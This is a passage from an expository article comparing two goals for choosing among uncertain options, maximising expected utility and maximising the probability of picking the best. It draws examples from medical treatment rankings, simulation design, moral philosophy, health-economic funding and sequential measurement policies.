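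When an option is removed, the second-best option in each state where it was best becomes the best there. C was best in state 2, where A was second-best, so A gained all of C's probability of being best.

Adding near-copies of an option can have the opposite effect. If A and B are the only options, A is best with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. If A is replaced with two versions that differ by a tiny amount, and either is equally likely to be the better one, each version is best with probability 0.275, so B becomes the option most likely to be best. Exact copies would not do this, because options that tie for best all count as best. An engineer's choice between two kinds of design could therefore depend on how many variants of each kind are on the list.

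Ades and colleagues consider it important that a treatment's expected value does not depend on the values of the other treatments. They find that the available options can affect the choice between two treatments under another probability-based rule, from the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for medical guidelines. This rule moves a treatment up the ranking if the probability that it beats another by a clinically important margin is above a cutoff such as 0.975, and it recommends the highest-ranked treatments. In one of their examples, the rule recommends both A and B when these are the only new treatments. When C is added, the rule recommends only A, because A beats C by the required margin and probability, but B is too uncertain to do so. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is irrational for a choice to depend on the available options in this way.

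### Comparing options in pairs

A decision-maker might instead compare the options two at a time and always keep the one more likely to be better. This criterion differs from the probability of being best, and it can produce a cycle, in which for every option there is another that is more likely to be better. Steinhaus and Trybuła described such cycles in 1959. Suppose that A, B and C are independent and that each is equally likely to take any of three values: 2, 4 or 9 for A; 1, 6 or 8 for B; and 3, 5 or 7 for C. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, each with probability 5/9.

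Ranking options by their probability of being best cannot produce a cycle on a fixed menu, because each option has a single probability. In this example, the probabilities are 10/27 for A, 10/27 for B and 7/27 for C. Ranking by expected utility cannot produce a cycle either, and here every option has an expected utility of 5.

Even when pairwise comparisons do not cycle, the option they favor may not be the one most likely to be best. *Some Probability Paradoxes in Choice from Among Random Alternatives* (Blyth, 1972) discusses cases in which the option that wins every pairwise comparison is the least likely to be best overall. The table gives an example with independent options.

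| Option | Possible utilities | Expected utility | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 for certain | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| B | 2 (probability 0.56), 4 (0.22) or 6 (0.22) | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 (probability 0.51) or 5 (0.49) | 2.96 | 0.38 |

A is better than B with probability 0.56 and better than C with probability 0.51, and B is better than C with probability 0.62. Pairwise comparison therefore selects A, whereas expected utility selects B and the probability of being best selects C.

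Rücker and Schwarzer point out that with normal posteriors, pairwise comparisons always rank the options by their means, whatever the variances, so the comparisons can't cycle. Ranking by the probability of being best can still give a different order, as it did for the option worth 0.1 and its two uncertain rivals.

### Rankings of medical treatments

Medical researchers often have to rank treatments that no single trial has compared. A network meta-analysis combines many trials, so it can compare two treatments indirectly when both have been tested against the same third treatment. Some treatments appear in dozens of trials and others in only one, and this kind of imbalance can make the two goals select different treatments.

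Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis*, give the example of nine treatment categories, including placebo, for preventing cardiovascular disease in people with high blood pressure. The outcome was death from any cause. Only one study connected "conventional therapy" to the rest of the network, and the 95% confidence interval for its risk of death relative to placebo ran from 0.21 to 3.44. Conventional therapy had the highest probability of being best, but it tied for third by estimated effect. A category combining diuretics and beta-blockers came first by that measure, with a relative risk of 0.82. If utility is proportional to the estimated effect, the two goals select different treatments.

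To check that imprecision was the cause, Chiocchia and colleagues reduced the standard error of the only comparison involving conventional therapy from 0.7 to a fictional 0.01. Conventional therapy then fell from first to third on the probability of being best, and the diuretic and beta-blocker category ranked first on both measures.

In a diabetes analysis by Rücker and Schwarzer, metformin and pioglitazone had the same estimated effect to two decimal places, and both estimates were worse than rosiglitazone's. Pioglitazone had a 23% probability of being best and metformin 15%, although metformin's effect was estimated more precisely. Rücker and Schwarzer attribute this difference to pioglitazone's slightly better point estimate. With the estimates so close, pioglitazone's greater uncertainty is the more likely explanation, because a treatment with a worse estimate than the top treatment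 needs a wide posterior to have much chance of being best. Metformin had a 67% probability of being among the best three, compared with 64% for pioglitazone.

Davies and Galla (2020), in *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis*, looked for the same effect in simulated trials of four treatments. In their main simulations the treatments were equally effective, so an unbiased method would on average give each a probability of 0.25 of being best. Instead, the treatment with the fewest studies got too high a probability of being best and of being worst. The estimated effects showed no such bias. In one lopsided network with 21 studies, adding ten more studies of the most-studied pair barely reduced the total bias in the rank probabilities, while adding ten that compared the two least-studied treatments reduced it by about nine tenths.

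The priors may be part of the problem. Davies and Galla used very wide ones, with a variance of 10,000 for each treatment effect. With such a prior, a treatment with little evidence keeps a substantial probability of being far better than any treatment doctors have ever seen. A prior that treats the options as similar until the data show otherwise, like Berger and Deely's for baseball players, would make such extreme effects less probable. It would not remove the problem entirely, because a poorly studied treatment would usually still have a wider posterior than the others.

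*Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments only by the probability of being best, on the grounds that it ignores uncertainty and can favour treatments with little evidence. The second criticism is fair, but the first is misleading. A treatment's probability of being best depends on the uncertainty about its effect, and often increases with it, whereas a ranking by estimated effect ignores that uncertainty.

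A common alternative is SUCRA (surface under the cumulative ranking curve), which is the average of a treatment's probabilities of beating each rival. Ranking treatments by SUCRA therefore usually gives an order close to that of their means. In the example with an option certain to be worth 0.1 and two uncertain rivals, SUCRA is 0.54 for the certain option and 0.48 for each rival.

Chiocchia and colleagues reanalysed 232 published networks. The median rank correlation between the order by probability of being best and the order by estimated effect was 0.9, but the correlation was below 0.9 in 111 networks. The median correlation between the orders by SUCRA and by estimated effect was 1. Large imbalances in precision were rare. These correlations cover whole rankings, so they do not measure how often the two goals would lead to different first choices.

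Ades and colleagues compared the top treatments under different ranking methods in ten network meta-analyses behind British clinical guidelines. An expected-value rule selected every treatment that was at least as good as the standard one and within a clinically important margin of the best. When they took the same number of treatments from the top of the other rankings, ranking by probability of being best gave the same set in six of the ten analyses, and ranking by SUCRA did so in all ten.

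Sometimes the evidence is too weak to rank the options reliably. In *Visualizing Joint Ranking Distributions in Network Meta-Analysis with Hammock Plots*, Liang Zhen, Béliveau and Schonlau (2026) reanalysed 28 trials of eight clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Urokinase was the most likely to be best at preventing death within 30 to 35 days, but only accelerated alteplase, a faster way of giving an established drug, differed clearly from the reference treatment. Four ranking methods, including the probability of being best and the average effect, produced four different orders. The most probable complete order of the eight treatments had a posterior probability of only 1.28%.

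### The most probable best

In some problems, more sampling does not make the two goals select the same option. In *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, Kim, Kim and Song (2022) study simulations with uncertain inputs. For example, an engineer simulating layouts for a service centre may have only a rough estimate of how often customers arrive. The best layout can depend on the arrival rate, and running the simulation for longer will not reveal the true rate.

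Kim and colleagues suppose that the unknown input has a limited number of possible values, θ₁ to θ_B, with known probabilities p₁ to p_B. For each value, one option has the best average performance. An option's "preference probability" is the total probability of the input values for which it is best:

P(option i is best) = Σ p_b · 1{i is best when the input is θ_b},

where the indicator 1{·} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The most probable best is the option with the highest preference probability. Kim and colleagues note that it is the right choice for someone who cares only whether the chosen option is best for the true input, which is the second goal exactly. Medical researchers have used the same idea to find the treatment most likely to be the most cost-effective, given what a patient is willing to pay.

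If the three states in the first section's table are three possible inputs, B is the option most likely to be best. Averaging performance over the inputs selects A instead, as does choosing the option with the best worst case, since A never falls below 60 while B can fall to 50 and C to 40. Unlimited simulation would determine every entry in the table exactly but would not resolve this disagreement. Only better data about the input could. Kim and colleagues suggest using the preference probabilities to judge whether such data are worth collecting. If one option is far ahead, the risk of a wrong choice is low, but if several are close, more data on the input may reduce the risk.

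The engineer still needs simulation because the entries in the table are unknown at the start. The engineer must find the best option for each input, then add up the probabilities to find the most probable best. An error in the first step does not always change the final choice. If noise made B look better than A in state 3, B's preference probability would appear to be 0.70 instead of 0.45, and the engineer would still choose B. If noise made A look better than C in state 2, where their true utilities are 60 and 65, A's preference probability would appear to be 0.55, and the engineer would wrongly choose A. Kim and colleagues therefore weight each combination of option and input by how much it matters to the final choice, and their sampling procedures use these weights.

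## Arguments about which goal is reasonable

### The reward for being right

Maximising the probability of correct selection (PCS) maximises expected utility when the reward is 1 for choosing one of the best options and 0 for any other choice, because an option's expected reward is then its probability of being best. In the three-state table from the first section, B earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in the other states, so its expected reward is 0.45. Kim and colleagues list finance, marketing and machine-learning classification among the fields that use the PCS rule.

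Someone who believes that rational people maximise expected utility therefore can't reject the second goal for that reason alone. The dispute is about whether this reward could represent what a person cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors let a consequence include any fact about a person's situation that matters to that person. Having picked the best option could be such a fact, but an odd one, because it depends on options the person did not choose. B earns its reward in state 1 because it is worth 70 and A is worth 60. If A were worth 71, B would earn nothing, although owning B would be the same.

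Allowing such facts to count also makes it harder to call any choices inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, expected utility theory usually requires that an option that is permissible to choose from a list remain permissible when other options are removed. A person who maximises PCS can break this condition, as removing C from the table showed, unless "B, the best of three" and "B, the best of two" count as different consequences. But if every such difference counts, no pattern of choices is ever inconsistent. Treating the two as different is therefore credible only when the person has some reason to care about the comparison.

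Which goal is reasonable also depends on what the "true utilities" measure. In expected utility theory, a utility scale represents a person's preferences between gambles. The previous section described a choice between a sure 60 and a gamble that would probably give 70 but might give 0. If these numbers are utilities in that sense and leave out nothing the person cares about, the person already prefers the sure 60, and maximising PCS would go against that preference. Maximising PCS can be reasonable only if the numbers measure something else, such as yield or speed, or leave out something the person cares about.

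### The size of mistakes

The main objection to PCS is that it doesn't account for the size of the loss when the choice is wrong. *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, by He, Chick and Chen, illustrates this with an example from earlier work. A decision-maker who is wrong 99% of the time, at a cost of $1 per mistake, loses $0.99 on average. One who is wrong 1% of the time, at $1,000 per mistake, loses $10 on average. The second has a much higher PCS but loses about ten times as much.

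A defender of PCS can reply that mistakes within a single problem seldom differ this much. If every mistake results in the same loss c, the expected opportunity cost is c times the probability of a mistake, so maximizing PCS also minimizes expected opportunity cost. A defender can also use the probability of good selection, which ignores mistakes within a stated margin but still treats moderate and disastrous mistakes alike.

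Two well-known examples from philosophy are harder to answer, because in both the sensible option is certain not to be the best. The first is from Frank Jackson (1991). A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial one and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0, compared with 90 for A. But B and C each have a 0.5 probability of being the best drug, while A has no chance of being the best. A doctor who maximised PCS would therefore prescribe B or C, and half of such patients would die.

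The example doesn't depend on these exact numbers. If death has utility 0, a complete cure 1 and partial relief v, drug A has the highest expected utility whenever v is more than one half. For a minor skin complaint, v is surely close to 1.

The second example, due to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit, measures every outcome in lives. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and flood water is coming. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft and die if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner dies. Blocking neither is therefore never the best option, but it saves nine miners for certain, while blocking either shaft saves five on average.

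The disagreement is sharper when the rescuers have partial evidence. Suppose they think the miners are in the first shaft with probability 0.6. Blocking that shaft then has the highest PCS, but it saves only six miners on average. To save the most lives on average, the rescuers should block a shaft only when they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

Both examples rely on a safe option that cannot be best, and many selection problems have no such option. When the options are independent and equally uncertain, the two goals always lead to the same choice. This limits how often the objection matters in practice, but where a safe option exists, its safety does not count in its favor under PCS.

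Some philosophers would instead argue that Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug will in fact cure the patient. That claim gives little support to PCS, because Jill cannot act on it, and a 50% chance of prescribing the cure does not make up for a 50% chance of killing the patient. The encyclopedia entry treats Jackson's case as refuting the principle that people should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right.

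### Prizes and questions of identity

PCS is the right goal when only the best choice earns anything. Suppose a seed company offers £100 to anyone who names, before a long trial, which of three wheat varieties has the highest true yield. Suppose also that beliefs about the yields match the previous section's example, where A's yield is known and those of B and C are uncertain and independent. A has the highest expected yield, but its probability of being best is only 0.29, compared with 0.35 each for B and C. Naming A is therefore worth £29 on average, and naming B or C is worth £35. A farmer with the same beliefs who will grow and sell the wheat should choose A.

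The contestant and the farmer both maximise expected utility, but yield is the farmer's utility and only evidence about the contestant's. For the probability of correct selection to be the right goal, the prize must also go to the best option on the decision-maker's own list. An architect choosing which of two designs to enter in a competition also has to beat other firms' entries. Suppose the first design will score 60, the second will score 90 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, and the best outside entry will score 80. The first design is more likely to be the better of the two, but only the second can win.

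Scientific and historical questions about identity can have the same all-or-nothing structure. A geneticist may want to know which of five genes causes an inherited disease, and a historian may want to know who wrote an anonymous letter. Only one answer is true, and a wrong answer earns no partial credit, even if it was the second most likely. A researcher who has to give a single answer and wants it to be true should give the most probable one.

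But researchers rarely have to give only one answer. They can publish a probability for every candidate, which tells readers more than naming only the most probable one. Choosing what to do also differs from choosing which answer to give. A doctor who thinks that a lump is a harmless cyst with probability 0.9 and a cancer with probability 0.1 should say "probably a cyst" but still order a biopsy. Similarly, only the actual best hitter in a baseball league is a correct answer to the question of who was best, but a team hiring a hitter would be nearly as happy with one who is nearly as good.

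### Utilities known only in order

Sometimes a decision-maker can rank the options in each state but cannot say how much better one is than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of moral theories that rank murder as worse than lying but provide no way to compare that difference with the difference between lying and telling the truth. Expected utility is then undefined, but the probability that an option is best can still be calculated from the rankings.

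Other rules need only the rankings too, and they can select a different option. One is the Borda rule, which takes its name from a voting method. In each state, an option scores the number of options worse than it minus the number better than it, and the decision-maker averages these scores using the probabilities of the states. In the three-state table, the order is B, A, C in state 1, C, A, B in state 2, and A, B, C in state 3. The average scores are

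- A: 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.50
- B: 0.45 × 2 − 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.30
- C: −0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.80

The Borda rule selects A, and PCS selects B. The Borda score is a rescaled version of SUCRA, the medical ranking measure from the previous section. An option gets a higher Borda score for coming second than for coming last, while PCS treats the two alike. So a lack of numerical utilities is a reason to give up expected utility, but not by itself a reason to replace it with PCS.

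People also often know more than how the outcomes rank. Jill may be unable to put a number on how bad death would be, but she can be sure that partial relief is worth more than an even chance of a complete cure, and that is enough for her to choose drug A.

### Uncertainty about what is right

Moral philosophers have debated maximising PCS under the name "My Favourite Option", the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, when different theories may recommend different actions. Each theory corresponds to a state of the world, and the person's confidence in it, or credence, is its probability. An option's "choiceworthiness" according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true.

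Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that Ted Lockhart defended a similar principle in 1992. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Lockhart began with the rule that people should do what they are most confident is morally permissible. If someone is certain that giving to charity is permissible but doubts that keeping the money is, the rule favours giving. He then amended the rule for cases where rightness comes in degrees, proposing that people maximise the expected degree of rightness, which takes into account how wrong an option might be.

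This amendment requires some way to compare degrees of rightness across theories. Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. With only two options, one then scores 1 and the other 0 on each theory, and the rule becomes PCS again. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which option A is right and option B is slightly wrong, and 0.49 in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is right. A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.49 under Lockhart's rule, so it selects A. But if a slight wrong counts as 1 and a grave wrong as 100, the expected wrong is 49 for A and only 0.51 for B.

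With three or more options, Lockhart's rule can give credit to a compromise. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine for a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the whole vial to the woman produces welfare of 50 for her and 0 for the chimpanzee, splitting it produces 49 for each, and giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 0 for the woman and 100 for the chimpanzee. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

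| Option | Value if chimpanzee welfare doesn't count | Value if it counts fully | Expected value | Probability of being best | Lockhart's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Splitting the vial is certain to be slightly wrong, so maximizing the probability of correct selection rules it out, but maximizing expected value and following Lockhart's rule both lead to it. Lockhart's rule therefore reflects how an option compares with the others under a single theory, but not whether more is at stake under one theory than under another.

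MacAskill and Ord propose maximising expected choiceworthiness, without adjusting the stakes, whenever the theories can be compared. They argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. In their example, Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities matter morally. They argue that it would be strange if she had to find out which it was before she could decide what to eat.

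Critics of this view deny that stakes can be compared across theories. Gustafsson gives the example of two kinds of utilitarianism, one that aims to maximise total well-being and one that aims to maximise average well-being. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices, and any other exchange rate seems arbitrary. Gustafsson used to defend "My Favourite Theory", which avoids these comparisons because a person simply follows the theory in which they have the most credence.

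MacAskill and Ord object that this rule depends on how a person counts theories. Under the rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If the person then learns that there are two versions of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.3, the rival becomes the favourite, even if both versions recommend the same action. My Favourite Option avoids this problem because it adds up the credences in the theories that approve of an option. However, it depends on how a person counts options, as the earlier example of near-copies showed.

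MacAskill and Ord also argue that My Favourite Option can lead a person through a series of exchanges to a worse position. Suppose someone has credences of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 in three theories. From best to worst, the options are ranked A, A′, C, B on the first theory; C, B, A, A′ on the second; and B, A, A′, C on the third. The person starts with A and exchanges it for B, then B for C, then C for A′. Each exchange has a probability of about two thirds of being an improvement, but the person ends up with A′, which is worse than A on every theory.

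The exchanges harm only someone who considers one pair at a time and doesn't look ahead. A person who saw all four options at the start would take B, which has a 0.34 probability of being best. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that their own account can rank options inconsistently across different choices, and say the harm depends on whether people should foresee later choices. They put more weight on the objection that My Favourite Option ignores the size of wrongs.

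Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory because of an argument that also applies to My Favourite Option. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. If the new argument supports theory 1, the person will have to choose between a risky option, worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it supports theory 2, the risky option will instead be worth 1 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2. Both rules select the risky option in either case, because it is right with probability 0.6.

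If theory 1 is true, the argument will support it with probability 0.6, so always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. The expected value is also 3.4 on theory 2, while always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both. The person therefore knows in advance that the policy of doing what is most likely to be right has a lower expected value on every theory they take seriously.

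The argument never compares one theory's stakes with another's. On theory 1, the risky option gains 1 in one situation and loses 3 in the other, and those amounts are on the same scale. A person could avoid the problem by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring the new moral evidence. He shows that the Borda rule and the equal-gap rule fail in the same way. So PCS can still be criticized for ignoring the size of mistakes even when stakes cannot be compared across theories.

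Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires comparing value across theories, which may not be possible, and it is vulnerable to "swamping", in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes both problems to using the value a theory assigns to an option, and proposes using how much the person desires the option on the supposition that the theory is true. PCS avoids swamping because a theory with a credence of 0.01 can never add more than 0.01 to an option's score. But it does so by ignoring stakes altogether, including those of a theory with a credence of 0.49.

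### Which treatments a health service should fund

Health economists faced the choice between the two goals in practice, because health services must decide which treatments to pay for while the evidence is still uncertain. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If a health service is willing to pay λ for one QALY, a treatment's net benefit is

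λ × QALYs − cost.

Analysts use simulated draws of costs and QALYs to estimate each treatment's probability of having the highest net benefit. A graph of this probability against λ is called a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, and use the uncertainty to decide whether more research is worth its cost. On this view, the treatment with the highest curve is not necessarily the one to adopt, and a new treatment does not need to reach a high probability or statistical significance before adoption. The service has to provide some treatment in the meantime, so keeping the old one is also a choice, and patients can lose health as a result if the new one has the higher expected net benefit.

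Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001) applied this argument in a graph called the cost-effectiveness acceptability frontier. At each λ, the frontier shows the probability that the treatment with the highest expected net benefit is best, even if another treatment is more likely to be best. Kim and colleagues cite this work as an application of the most probable best, but Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher choose the treatment by expected net benefit and use the probabilities to describe the uncertainty.

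Suppose a new drug costs £9,000 more per patient than the standard treatment. It adds 0.25 QALYs with probability 0.8 and 2 QALYs with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.6. If λ is the value placed on one QALY, the drug has the higher expected net benefit when 0.6λ exceeds £9,000, that is, when λ is above £15,000. If the gain is 2 QALYs, the drug is worth its extra cost at any λ above £4,500, but if the gain is 0.25 QALYs, λ must be above £36,000.

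| Payment per QALY (λ) | Higher expected net benefit | More likely to be best | Height of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £4,500 | Standard | Standard | 1.0 |
| £4,500 to £15,000 | Standard | Standard | 0.8 |
| £15,000 to £36,000 | New drug | Standard | 0.2 |
| Above £36,000 | New drug | New drug | 1.0 |

At £20,000 per QALY, the new drug has an 80% chance of losing £4,000 in net benefit per patient and a 20% chance of gaining £31,000. Its expected gain is £3,000, so under Claxton's rule the service should adopt it, although it is probably the worse choice. If the service could first learn the true effect, it would use the drug only if it produced the gain, for an average of 0.2 × £31,000 = £6,200 per patient. Perfect information is worth the difference, £6,200 − £3,000 = £3,200 per patient, or £32 million for 10,000 patients. A good study could be worth a large part of that sum,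 but no study could be worth more.

One objection is that adoption is hard to undo. A hospital may have to buy equipment and train staff, and doctors may refuse to enrol patients in a trial once a drug is in routine use. These are good reasons to wait, but an analyst can include them in the expected net benefit of adopting now. They don't justify a rule that rejects a drug because it is probably worse, however large or small the possible gains and losses are.

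The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose recommendations determine which new treatments the health service in England must fund, mostly follows the first goal. Its committees look mainly at the extra cost per extra QALY, calculated from average costs and average QALYs. NICE also asks for the probability that a treatment is cost-effective, but doesn't set a minimum probability for recommending it. Committees are still more cautious about recommending a treatment when they are less sure of its cost per QALY. They can also recommend a promising treatment for a limited period while the company collects more data.

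### Choosing doses in cancer trials

Researchers who design early cancer trials often choose a dose by expected utility but judge the design by its probability of correct selection. In *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding*, Mukherjee, Takeda and Wason (2026) compare designs for trials that look for the best combination of doses of two drugs. They define a combination's utility as its response rate minus half its rate of serious side effects. In several of the designs, the researcher first excludes any combination that is very probably too toxic or too weak, then selects the remaining combination with the highest posterior mean utility. They prove that this choice minimises the expected loss if responses and side effects contribute separately to the loss.

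The researchers simulated 5,000 trials per scenario to compare the designs. They recommend their new design, which shares information between trials in different cancers, partly because it selects the correct combination more often than designs that treat each cancer separately. The percentage of correct selections is a standard measure in this field. It is easy to compare across scenarios, and it suited older trials, which aimed to find the highest dose with an acceptable rate of side effects.

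The percentage of correct selections can be misleading when some wrong doses are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose dose 1 has a response rate of 50% and a side-effect rate of 20%, for a utility of 0.40. Dose 2 has rates of 48% and 20%, for a utility of 0.38, and dose 3 has rates of 30% and 30%, for a utility of 0.15. One design selects dose 1 in 60% of trials and dose 3 in the rest, while another selects dose 1 in 50% and dose 2 in the rest. The first design has the higher percentage of correct selections, but its average utility is 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the second. Researchers could report this average next to the percentage with almost no extra work, since the simulation already contains the true utility of every dose.

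## Choosing the next measurement by looking one step ahead

When a decision-maker can still take samples, the goal also affects what to measure next. The best next measurement depends on which measurements could follow it, so finding the ideal policy requires planning all of them together.

### The ideal policy

Peng and colleagues write the problem as a dynamic programme, a calculation that starts with the last decision and works backwards. Suppose the decision-maker can take T samples. For every set of data that could exist after the last one, the value of choosing well is

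V_T(data) = max over i of E[reward for choosing option i | data].

As before, the reward is 1 or 0 for the probability of correct selection (PCS) and uᵢ − u* for the expected opportunity cost. Every earlier step uses the Bellman equation:

V_t(data) = max over i of E[V_{t+1}(data plus one sample of option i) | data].

The decision-maker works out the value of every possible final data set, uses those values to find the best last sample for every data set of size T − 1, and continues back to the start. The resulting plan gives the next sample for every possible series of readings. Changing the goal changes only the final rewards, but every earlier value depends on them, so the goal can change even the first sample.

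The difficulty is the number of possible data sets. When samples record only success or failure, the decision-maker needs to know each option's counts of successes and failures. Peng and colleagues' formula gives 176,851 combinations of these counts for two options after 100 samples, which a computer can handle easily. For ten options, it gives about 5 × 10²¹. In Herrmann and Mehta's problems, there are 36 pairs of option and attribute to measure and 15 possible readings of each, so one sample has 540 possible outcomes. They estimate roughly 540ᵗ possible data sets after t samples, or about 10⁴⁹² for their 180 samples. That figure counts the same readings in a different order as a different data set, but ignoring order would still leave up to about 10¹⁷⁴.

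### The knowledge gradient

A common shortcut is to choose each sample as if it were the last. The best-known method of this kind is the knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik analysed in 2008. Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, trace it to a 1994 paper by Gupta and Miescke. It has four steps:

1. Take one measurement that is available now, and list the readings it might give and the probability of each under current beliefs.
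2. For each reading, update the beliefs and find the highest score that any option would then have.
3. Average these highest scores, weighting each by the probability of its reading.
4. Repeat this for every available measurement, and make the one with the highest average.

After the real reading comes in, the decision-maker updates the beliefs and starts again. The same steps serve both goals, and only the score differs. For expected utility, an option's score is its posterior mean utility. For PCS, it is the posterior probability that the option is best. The value of a measurement is the expected improvement in the highest score:

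value = E[highest score after the sample] − highest score now.

The final score is the current score plus the improvements from all later samples, so a natural shortcut is to choose the sample with the largest next improvement each time. This is optimal when only one sample remains. With more samples left, it can choose badly because the calculation leaves out how one sample could make a later one more useful. Looking further ahead quickly increases the number of outcomes to consider. In Herrmann and Mehta's problems, there are 540 outcomes for one step ahead, 291,600 for two, and more than 157 million for three.

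For expected utility and independent normal posteriors, the value has a closed form, as Hong and colleagues note. It can be written as

value of sampling option i = s · [φ(d/s) − (d/s) · Φ(−d/s)],

where φ is the standard normal density. Here d is the distance between option i's posterior mean and the highest posterior mean among the other options, and s is the standard deviation of the change that the sample would make to option i's posterior mean. A sample is worth more when the option is close to the best of the others and when the reading could move its mean a long way. PCS has no such formula in general, because with three or more options the probability of being best is itself an integral.

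### An example with one measurement

Suppose there are three options. S is certain to be worth 50. X is worth 51 or 49 with equal probability. Y is worth 100 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise, independently of X. The decision-maker can make one exact measurement, of either X or Y.

Before any measurement, S and X each have an expected utility of 50, and Y has 28. Y is best with probability 0.1. Otherwise Y is worth only 20, and S and X are equally likely to be best, so each is best with an overall probability of 0.45. Either S or X is therefore an optimal choice under both goals.

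Suppose the decision-maker measures X. They then choose X if it is worth 51 and S if X is worth 49, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 51 + 0.5 × 50 = 50.5. In both cases the chosen option is best unless Y is worth 100, so PCS is 0.9.

Suppose the decision-maker measures Y instead. If Y is worth 100, the decision-maker chooses it and is certain to be right. If Y is worth 20, the choice is between S and X, each with an expected utility of 50 and a probability of 0.5 of being best. Measuring Y therefore gives an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 and a PCS of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

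| Measurement | Expected utility | Gain | PCS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | | 0.45 | |
| X | 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Y | 55 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A decision-maker who maximises expected utility measures Y, and one who maximises PCS measures X. They would agree on which option to choose after any reading, so they disagree only about what to measure. The next table shows what each ends up with if the one who measures Y takes S whenever Y is worth 20.

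| True utilities | Probability | Best option | Result of measuring Y | Result of measuring X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 51, Y = 100 | 0.05 | Y | 100 | 51 |
| X = 49, Y = 100 | 0.05 | Y | 100 | 50 |
| X = 51, Y = 20 | 0.45 | X | 50 | 51 |
| X = 49, Y = 20 | 0.45 | S | 50 | 50 |

Measuring Y leads to 100 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.9. Measuring X leads to 51 or 50 with equal probability. Someone who measures Y chooses wrongly 45% of the time but never loses more than 1, so the expected opportunity cost is 0.45. Someone who measures X chooses wrongly only 10% of the time but loses 49 or 50 with each mistake, so the expected opportunity cost is 4.95.

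In a single problem of this kind, measuring X gives a better result than measuring Y with probability 0.45 and a worse one with probability 0.10. But over 100 separate problems, always measuring Y gives the higher total more than 99.9% of the time, because one or two successes with Y outweigh dozens of losses of 1.

The disagreement doesn't depend on these exact numbers. If p is the probability that Y is worth 100, measuring Y is better for expected utility when p is above 0.01, but better for PCS only when p is above one third. Between those values, the best measurement depends on which goal is used. The size of the prize does not affect PCS. If Y were worth 300 instead of 100 with probability 0.1, measuring it would gain 25 units of expected utility, but still only 0.10 of PCS.

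With a second measurement, the decision-maker could measure both X and Y and always choose the best option, for a PCS of 1 and an expected utility of 55.45. The two goals would still favor different first measurements, but the order would matter only if something might prevent the second.

### When no single measurement seems useful

The one-step method can fail when a decision-maker needs several measurements before changing the choice. Suppose option R has a certain utility of 16. Option D has two attributes, and its utility is the sum of their scores. Each score is independently 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and one measurement reveals one score exactly.

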